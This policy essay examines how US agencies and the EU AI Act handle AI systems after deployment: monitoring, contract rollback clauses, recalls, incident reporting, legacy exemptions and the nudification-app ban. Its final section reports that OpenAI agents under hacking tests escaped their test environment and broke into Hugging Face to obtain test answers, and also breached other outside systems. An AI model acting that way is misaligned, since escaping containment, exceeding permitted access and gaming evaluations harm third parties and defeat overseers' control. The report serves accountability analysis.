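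Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some systems. The Department of Energy did this for two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory involving Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These decisions may have been right, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system is much easier than testing it, so an agency facing a deadline has an obvious reason to reclassify.

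Several agencies were still using systems with unfinished safeguards. NASA's one high-impact use lacked an independent review, and its monitoring procedures were still in development. The State Department's two remaining uses had no information about appeals. On a plain reading of the rule, an agency without a waiver should have stopped using any deployed system with such a gap. FedScoop found almost no waivers. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos, but it classed the tool as not high-impact, in which case it didn't need a waiver.

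The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not published updated inventories. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. Without an updated inventory, the public could not tell whether the department had met the requirements, waived them or ignored them. The department had been through more than 50 days of a partial government shutdown, but it had had a year's notice.

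The problems continued after the deadline. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general found that it needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

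The definition of high-impact AI may be a bigger weakness than missed deadlines. In August the federal personnel office advised that AI that supports evaluating job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are compatible only if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. If a manager reads only the 20 applications out of 500 that the software ranks highest, the ranking is in practice the basis for rejecting the other 480.

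### Why compliance depends on the contract

An agency that buys AI cannot monitor or repair it without the vendor's cooperation. In 2024, OMB suggested that agencies ask vendors to help "voluntarily", which left an agency with little it could do if the vendor refused. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, instead tells agencies what to put in their contracts.

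Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and give it the access and time to do so. The agency must use data it has defined itself for its independent evaluations, and this data should resemble the real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor. Contracts must also ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact AI and protect the agency from becoming so dependent on one vendor that it cannot afford to switch.

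The contract terms that would help most after a bad update are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to fix unacceptable behaviour. It also encourages them to require that new versions meet performance standards before release, or that vendors roll back versions that fail. Agencies should also consider requiring notice of new AI features. Where practicable, they should set "sunset criteria" for ending use, such as higher costs or worse performance.

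Suppose an agency uses a hosted model to process 50,000 benefit claims a year, with errors in 4% of cases. The vendor installs a new version that makes errors in 8% of cases, which adds about 40 wrong decisions a week. If the contract contains only the compulsory terms, the agency can discover the increase but may not be able to get the old version back. It must then accept the errors, persuade the vendor to help or switch the system off. With a rollback clause, it could restore the old version while the vendor worked on the new one.

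Many agencies probably reached the April 2026 deadline without even the compulsory contract terms. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after 3 April 2025, and to older contracts only when the agency exercises an option to renew or extend them. So an agency could have been responsible for monitoring a system that its contract gave it no right to test. It could still send the model test questions, unless the vendor's terms restricted benchmarking.

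Military buyers have a similar problem. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary AI project through the Defense Department's rules for buying software. The core guidance gave weak or no direction on what should trigger retraining and how to manage drift, although supplementary documents filled some of the gaps. The study examined the rules and not real programmes, some of which may do better through their own efforts.

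### The rules against "ideological" AI

A federal supplier's model can also become unacceptable because the government changes its requirements. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. He argued in the order that a government model should not sacrifice accuracy to a social or political agenda, and gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. New contracts were to require the vendor to pay decommissioning costs if the agency ended the contract because the vendor had not complied and had not fixed the problem.

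Deciding when a model has failed is difficult. An agency can check dates and statistics against reliable sources, but two officials could read the same 100 answers about immigration and disagree about how many were ideological. A vendor cannot retrain a model to pass a test whose standard depends on the examiner, and the standard may change with the next administration. Under the 2024 memorandum, agencies had to reduce harmful disparities between groups. The 2025 order treats "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology that can distort a model, so a vendor's earlier work on fairness could now count against the vendor.

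The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had serious objections to the draft, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). GSA removed the principles from most of the final version, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty.

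Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, and the government can still evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who welcomed the cuts as a sign of how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could label any content they disliked as ideological.

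The final clause is better than the draft because a contractor can show what it did to improve accuracy. The power to look for ideological content adds little except discretion for officials. The Pentagon is applying the policy too. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo in October on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

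### The instruction to stop using Anthropic's products

The Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow the military to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This dispute was separate from the export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June.

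The government argued that elected officials and commanders should decide how the military uses lawful tools, not a private company. It also saw a danger in relying on a supplier that might restrict its product during an operation. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance would violate basic rights. It said the government was punishing it for its views with a power meant for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

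Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the president's instruction and the designation, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered that case. After the two rulings, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the Defense Department could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts.

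The military had a fair reason to want a supplier without such restrictions, but it could have ended its own contract to get one. The government's case for an immediate stop at civilian agencies was much weaker. An agency that used Claude to summarise public comments was not involved in a dispute over weapons, and nobody had to show that the model was failing at that job. The six-month phase-out also fits poorly with the claim of a serious security risk, though it was sensible if the military had no substitute ready.

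An agency may be instructed at short notice to replace a model that passes every test, and a court may reverse that instruction after the agency has paid to switch. M-25-22's protections against dependence on one vendor, such as portable data, are therefore useful even when a system works well.

### What remains after a system is switched off

Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) divides what is left behind into six kinds and gives a question for detecting each.

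| What remains | Question for the agency |
|---|---|
| Harm from past decisions | Are particular people still suffering from what the system decided? |
| Contaminated records | Do files still contain the system's classifications? |
| Dependent procedures | Does the work still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
| Lost skills | Could staff do the job competently without it? |
| Unassigned responsibility | Can the agency name someone who must put things right? |
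| Lost trust | Do outsiders still distrust the agency, even if the system never affected them? |

Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example shuts down its model after the model has wrongly marked 2,000 claimants as suspicious. Those people may still be waiting for money. If the marks stay in their files, officials may distrust their next claims, and a replacement model trained on the files will learn the same mistakes. If another program uses the old model's score to decide which claims to pay first, it could fail or treat a missing score as zero.

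The agency also needs people to take over the work. If each of the 50,000 claims takes 20 minutes by hand, the agency will need about 16,700 hours of work a year, or roughly nine full-time employees. An agency that cut those posts when it installed the model cannot quickly refill them, and new staff will lack the experience of those who left. This problem is already visible at the Department of Agriculture, where an IT official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency with too few staff to check the AI's work is unlikely to have enough to do all of it by hand.

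Frimpong's best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims for possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021. That year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Switching off the model did not repair the families' finances, though harsh repayment rules and officials' own decisions had also caused much of the harm.

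The other example is weaker. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Recruiters had seen its recommendations, so the tool might have influenced their later judgment, but, as Frimpong acknowledges, nobody has published evidence that it did.

Frimpong proposes a shutdown procedure in which an organisation first defines what triggers withdrawal and preserves the system's outputs and decision logs. It then checks its records, procedures and staff skills, gives affected people a way to seek correction, and names an officer responsible for the remaining risks. Few organisations would do this voluntarily, because the documents could help people sue them. Frimpong therefore suggests that regulators or large buyers require it, with some legal protection for those who report failures honestly.

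Federal agencies have only parts of such a procedure. M-25-22 covers access to data when a contract ends, and M-25-21 provides for appeals, but neither requires an agency to look for past decisions that a discontinued system got wrong. Since agencies no longer have to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, many of those harmed would not know they had grounds to complain. The evidence may also disappear, because the National Archives advised in August 2026 that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Before switching off a high-impact system, an agency should at least save the system's outputs and a list of the people affected, because without them nobody can find the cases that need correcting.

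## The EU AI Act and high-risk systems already in use

The US rule on minimum practices covers only federal agencies, so a supermarket can use software to reject job applicants without following it. The European Union's AI Act covers companies as well as public bodies, and it gives both providers and deployers duties after release. The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added a new ban.

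### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. This applies if the product needs an assessment by an outside body and the system either serves a safety function or could endanger people or property by failing. The 2026 amendment excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient.

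The rules for Annex III uses will start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Because of the postponement, related parts of the Act start on different dates. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, on incident reports, and Article 79, on the powers of authorities. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later, as does Article 26, on deployers. On the most natural reading, the provider of a hiring tool does not have to report incidents until December 2027. Authorities can already use Article 79 against banned systems, because it covers any AI system that endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

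### Monitoring a hiring tool

Suppose a Danish company releases software in January 2028 that ranks job applicants. A Spanish supermarket chain uses it to rank 40,000 applications a year, half of them from women, and interviews the top 10%. At first the tool picks 2,000 men and 2,000 women. Then a new law lengthens parental leave, and more women's CVs show a gap of a year or more. The tool learned from past hiring to prefer unbroken careers, so it ranks these women lower. A year later it picks 2,800 men and 1,200 women, although nobody has changed the software.

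Article 72 of the amended Act, in the European Commission's edition, makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for monitoring it. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Monitoring should be proportionate to the risk, and the provider must write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation.

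The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, three months before the rules reach hiring tools. It originally had the power to impose a standard template, but the 2026 amendment made the template voluntary so that providers could adapt their plans to their own organisations. Article 72 does not specify how large a gap between men and women should trigger action, so a provider could write a thorough plan that does not commit it to any action.

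The provider also needs its customers' help, because it may see the rankings without knowing whom the chain interviewed or hired. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and pass relevant information to the provider. The provider can therefore get this data by instructing customers to compare the results for men and women every three months. The chain has much less reason to make the comparison if the instructions don't mention it.

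Checking for racial bias is harder, because EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The 2026 amendment lets deployers, as well as providers, use such data to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough, provided they delete it afterwards. The amendment does not require deployers to check for bias.

Article 26 also requires the chain to assign oversight of the tool to people with the competence and authority to do it, and to tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the chain controls the tool's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. That minimum is too short in this case, because the chain could not compare this year's rankings with last year's.

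### Suspending, correcting and recalling the tool

The chain must suspend the tool if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. A tool that picks 14% of men and 6% of women would surely give the chain sufficient reason, even without proof of discrimination.

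While the tool is off, somebody has to read the applications. At five minutes each, 40,000 applications take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. Article 26 sets no conditions for switching the tool back on, so the chain should ask for test results from the corrected version first.

Under *Article 20*, if the provider has reason to consider that the tool does not conform to the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, "as appropriate", and inform its customers. If the tool endangers people's rights, the provider must also investigate the causes with the customer that reported the problem and tell the authorities. The Act defines withdrawal and recall in *Article 3*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes as amended.

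| Measure | Meaning in the Act | What it would mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Bringing the system into conformity | The provider retrains the tool so that career gaps no longer lower the score |
| Withdrawal | "any measure aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from reaching the market | New customers cannot buy it, but existing customers keep it |
| Recall | Any measure to get the system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it | Existing customers lose it |

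A recall under the Act always takes the system away from its users, unlike many US recalls. Withdrawal alone would be the wrong response here because the supermarket would go on rejecting women. The provider should disable the ranking for affected customers while it retrains the model.

### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Sex discrimination in hiring is such a breach, so the provider would have to report it to the authority in Spain, where it happened.

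Article 73 requires providers to report an incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If someone died, they must report as soon as they suspect the system was the cause. The article sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns of the incident.

| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
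| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

An infringement can be widespread if it harms people's collective interests in at least two member states other than the one where it originated and the one where the provider is based. If employers in both Spain and Italy were rejecting women because of the Danish tool, the provider might have only two days to report it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

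The definition covers gradual decline better than the US rules for medical devices do. A pattern across thousands of applications can itself be the breach, so nobody has to identify a single failure. But it is hard to say on which day a provider "becomes aware" of a pattern if, for example, the gap in outcomes between men and women grows from two percentage points in March to four in June and eight in December.

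The Commission's guidance ought to settle such questions, but it missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the first purpose of reporting as warning authorities early about harmful patterns. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the final version among the documents the Commission planned for 2026, but the final version does not appear to have come out by early December.

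Article 73 also protects evidence by requiring a provider that is investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Waymo finished repairing its school-bus software before it decided on a recall. In the EU, a provider of a high-risk system would have to inform the authorities before making a repair of this kind during its investigation if the repair could affect that evaluation. The provider does not need their permission, so the delay can be short. Keeping a copy of the faulty version would further protect the evidence.

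### What the authority can do

The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. Under *Article 79*, if the authority has sufficient reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the tool complies with the Act and involve the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. If it finds a violation, it must require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within at most 15 working days. The provider must also correct the tool for its customers elsewhere in the EU.

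Three weeks is very little time to retrain and test a model. Mass General Brigham's trial of its new sepsis alarm took five and a half months. A provider that receives such an order will therefore usually have to restore an earlier version or switch the tool off. Restoring an earlier version would not help the Danish company, because that version would have learned the same bias toward unbroken careers.

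If the provider does too little, the authority must impose provisional measures, such as banning or restricting the tool in Spain or ordering a recall. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months (30 days for a banned practice), the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take suitable action in their own markets. If the Danish company had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office would normally do this work instead.

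### How often companies already do this

These duties depend on providers and deployers looking for problems, and public evidence suggests that many do not. Mumtaz and colleagues studied 480 incidents and found that outsiders had revealed nearly all of them. They also checked the reports for signs of nine legal or voluntary duties. They had started with 1,365 records and removed those from before 2020, along with scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with oversight after release.

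| Duty | What the reports showed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring under Article 72 | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Incident reporting under Article 73 | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which it could apply |
| Continuous monitoring under NIST's framework | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Assessment of privacy risks under EU data protection law | Evidence in 0.4% |

The study misleadingly calls missing evidence of compliance with the AI Act "non-compliance". The duties on high-risk systems had not taken effect when these incidents happened, and many of the systems would fall outside the Act anyway. The evidence also came from automated searches of public reports, and a journalist writing about a biased hiring tool has little reason to mention the vendor's monitoring plan. On data protection law, the study was inconclusive in 92.2% of the 219 relevant cases.

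The figures are therefore better evidence of what the public can see than of what companies do. Even so, a company under public attack for a harmful system has good reason to mention any monitoring it did, and few of these companies seem to have mentioned any. Many providers will probably have to build their monitoring from scratch before December 2027. The Act may also expose more failures, because rejected applicants who know that software ranked them are more likely to question the result.

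### When retraining requires a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must demonstrate through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

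Whether retraining meets this definition depends on what it changes and whether the provider planned those changes. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider settled them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. This resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical devices. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) sorts the main kinds of change, and its categories give the following results for the hiring tool.

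| Change to the hiring tool | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Retraining every three months on new applications, within limits on accuracy and bias in the original documentation | No |
| Unplanned retraining that makes accuracy materially different | Yes |
| Rejecting applicants automatically when the tool was meant only to advise recruiters | Yes, because the intended purpose has changed |
| Updating a software library | Only if the update was unplanned and affects compliance |
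| Unplanned redesign of the screen that explains each ranking | Yes, if it affects compliance with the rules on transparency or oversight |

The definition covers any unplanned change that "affects" compliance, for better or worse. Read literally, it could include retraining that stops the tool from discriminating. The provider could then face both an order to correct the tool within 15 working days and a duty to reassess it before supplying the corrected version. To avoid this, the provider should include retraining to correct bias in its original plan, along with the tests each new version must pass.

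A new assessment is less of an obstacle for a hiring tool than an FDA application is for a medical device. Outside bodies assess only the biometric systems among Annex III uses, so the Danish company would assess its own tool. This saves time, but the company also initially decides whether a change is substantial, and it has an interest in deciding that it is not.

If the supermarket makes the substantial modification, for example by training the tool further on its own staff records, it becomes the provider of the modified system. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then supply technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and give the access needed for testing. Without these, the supermarket would have to vouch for a model it could not examine.

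### Changes that users cannot see

An update that stays within the plan can still mislead the people who use the system. Suppose the supermarket's recruiters have learned that the tool underrates people who are changing careers, so they read those applications themselves. A planned retraining fixes this, but the new version underrates recent graduates instead. Its overall accuracy is the same, and no new assessment is necessary. The recruiters keep reading the career changers' applications, though they no longer need to, and miss the graduates whom the tool now underrates.

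Ferrario and Hatherley call this kind of problem update opacity, which occurs when users cannot tell why a new version gives a different answer to the same input. They argue that the Act is too coarse to deal with it because its test for a substantial modification identifies only changes that matter legally. Announcing every update would overwhelm recruiters with technical notes, while announcing none would leave them relying on old habits. Stopping updates would let the model become outdated.

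They propose that a provider choose in advance which qualities to measure, such as accuracy, security and stability across groups, and how to measure each one. The system's level at time t is then

T(t) = L(m(t))

where m(t) is the list of measurements at that time and L is a rule that sorts them into a few levels. In their simplest example, accuracy is the only measurement and the boundaries are at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.97 to 0.92 leaves the system on the top level, while a fall to 0.89 moves it down and calls for a response such as a review. A second set of thresholds determines when users should hear about a change within a level. The supermarket's recruiters might get a notice whenever the average ranking of any large group of applicants moved by more than five percentage points.

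Ferrario and Hatherley prefer fixed levels to a sliding scale so that small fluctuations don't keep triggering reviews. But a system whose accuracy hovers around a boundary of 0.9 would cross it repeatedly, so a provider would also need a margin, or several low readings in a row, before acting. They leave the hardest part, choosing the measures and thresholds, to providers and deployers, but their proposal would still improve on silent updates.

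### Systems older than the rules

Almost none of these duties would apply if the Danish company had released its tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* gives the amended rules for systems already in use.

| Older system | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any system that the Act bans | The banned use must end, whatever the system's age |
| High-risk system, private sector | The Act applies only after significant changes in its design |
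| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| AI in the EU's large databases for borders and policing, if released before 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video, if released before 2 August 2026 | Had to start marking its output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

The exemption covers high-risk systems released before the relevant rules start, so postponing the rules also enlarged the exemption. Hiring tools released between August 2026 and December 2027 would have had to comply under the original dates but now do not.

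The exemption also covers copies the provider has not yet sold. According to the EU's explanation in the amendment, a provider that lawfully supplies one unit before the deadline may keep supplying others of the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged. A company could sell its hiring tool to one customer on 1 December 2027 and sell the unchanged tool to hundreds more over the following years.

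The Act does not define "significant change in design". A recital in the original Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", but this helps only partly. The provider of a new system can keep a change from counting as a substantial modification by planning it in the first conformity assessment, but an older system never had one. A cautious provider would therefore assume that any retraining with a material effect on accuracy or bias could end the exemption.

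The marking rule is much simpler because it has a fixed date. Providers of older generative systems got four months longer to comply than providers of new ones (the Commission had proposed six). They can often comply by adding a machine-readable mark to each finished image or recording instead of retraining the system.

### A ban that removes products from the market

The ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude pictures, has applied since 2 December 2026, with no exemption for older products. Under the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

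The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act's rules and delay some of them. It did not list the ban, which was not in the original Act, among the main changes. Parliament and the member states apparently added the ban during the negotiations and approved the final text in June 2026. They cited the spread of these apps since the original Act, the lasting harm to victims, most of them women, and the ease of abusing people on a large scale.

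A provider may not supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. An app that digitally undresses anyone in an uploaded photograph must therefore leave the market, because retraining would not make its purpose lawful. It could stay only as a different product that reliably collects and records the consent of the person in the picture.

The rule for a general image generator is more lenient. Its provider breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. The provider can comply by training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, or blocking abusive users. A filter can be enough here because the rule applies to what the system produces, whereas a filter did not satisfy an order to delete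 a model.

The Commission has said that the Act's bans apply to all systems, regardless of when they reached the market. It published that view before the ban on nudification apps existed, and providers of older apps might argue that this ban does not cover them. It forbids "placing on the market", which the Act defines as the first supply of a system, and they did that before December. But exempting every existing nudification app would make the ban almost pointless.

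The ban on use does not cover people who use the apps at home, because it applies only to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate may be committing a crime under national law but is not breaking the AI Act. The ban therefore has to work mainly by cutting off supply, which is difficult when the model is available for download. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to banned practices, and providers must take whatever corrective measures are reasonable given how they released the system.

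### Does the exemption reward leaving old models alone?

The law gives providers a reason not to improve high-risk systems used in the private sector. Suppose a provider could retrain and test an exempt hiring tool for €50,000 and expects this to bring in €120,000 of extra sales, a gain of €70,000. If retraining also ends the exemption and compliance costs €150,000, the provider loses €80,000 instead. This calculation leaves out the benefit of fairer rankings to applicants, who are not the provider's customers.

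There are good arguments for some exemption. A company that obeyed the law when it designed a product can reasonably object to redesigning it at once, and an early deadline might drive useful systems from small providers off the market. Other laws still apply, so an employer that rejects women because of a biased tool is breaking equality law however old the tool is. Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so Spain could require employers to monitor older hiring tools.

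Commercial pressure will also limit the problem, because a hiring tool that does not recognise new job titles or qualifications will lose customers. Few providers can therefore leave one unchanged for ten years. However, customers notice missing job titles much sooner than they notice bias. A provider could keep its customers by updating the lists and screens around an old model, and argue that these updates are not a significant change in design.

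The objection is strongest for monitoring, because the exempt models are the oldest and the most likely to have drifted. An exempt provider does not have to look for drift or report serious incidents under the Act, and its customers have no duty under Article 26 to suspend the tool. Equality law gives rejected applicants a right to complain, but an applicant who sees only their own rejection can't tell that the tool picked 2,800 men and 1,200 women.

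The EU could keep the exemption from the design rules while applying the duties to monitor, report and suspend to every high-risk system in use. Providers would not have to rebuild their systems, though they would have to pay for the monitoring. The EU could also set a compliance deadline for private systems, as it has for those intended for public authorities. If the deadline were in 2030, a provider could delay compliance until then by leaving its model unchanged, but could not avoid it altogether.

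## EU powers over general-purpose models and the OpenAI agent incidents

The EU already enforces its rules for general-purpose AI models, more than a year before its rules for new hiring tools take effect. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build it into their own products. Providers have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission's AI Office enforces them across the EU, so a provider does not face a separate authority in each country.

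All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

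### How quickly a provider must report

Under Article 55, providers of these advanced models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The article sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, is more specific. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta did not. Commitment 9 of the code contains the promises on incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

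| What the model contributed to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. The first report can be brief. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing, which should make the provider's lawyers less reluctant to send the first report.

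The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has a weak legal basis, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the Commission's guidance includes such breaches but is not binding. The Code is not binding either. If a signatory misses the deadline, the Commission must show that Article 55 covered the incident before it can fine the company for not reporting it.

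### What the Commission can demand

The table combines Christoph's account of the Commission's powers with the one in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall").

| Article | Power | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A false, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine |
| 92 | Test a model or appoint experts to test it | The provider must give access, including to source code if the Commission asks |
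| 93 | Request corrective measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding |
| 101 | Impose fines | The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Providers can also be fined for ignoring a "request" under Article 93, so these requests are binding in practice.

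The European Commission's *Article 93* sets uneven conditions for the Commission's powers. The clause on making providers comply with their duties refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives in the EU, but not to Article 55, which includes the duty to report incidents. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to report an incident, but it is not clear that it can use this clause to make the provider report better in future. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has only the general condition that a measure must be necessary and appropriate. A provider facing a recall would surely argue that the threshold for such a harsh measure cannot be lower than for the others.

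The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had only 36 people when the powers began. In late August the AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers.

### When OpenAI knew and when it reported

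By then, OpenAI's agents had interfered with several outside computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

| Incident in 2026 | When OpenAI knew | When it told the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| May: thousands of agents post on a German-language wiki | Reportedly weeks before it confirmed the incident on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
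| May: agents use RubyGems, a public library of software, possibly to attack it | Unknown | No formal report to the EU by 18 September |
| June: an agent breaches a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | About a month before it told the government | September, to Australia |
| July: agents break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | After Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, according to OpenAI | Before 21 July, to the EU |

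OpenAI seems to have reported the Hugging Face breach on time. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to HSF Kramer (2026), OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after that disclosure, and it made its own role public on 21 July.

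A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If these accounts are right, OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline, but partly because it had failed to notice what its agents were doing. The deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time.

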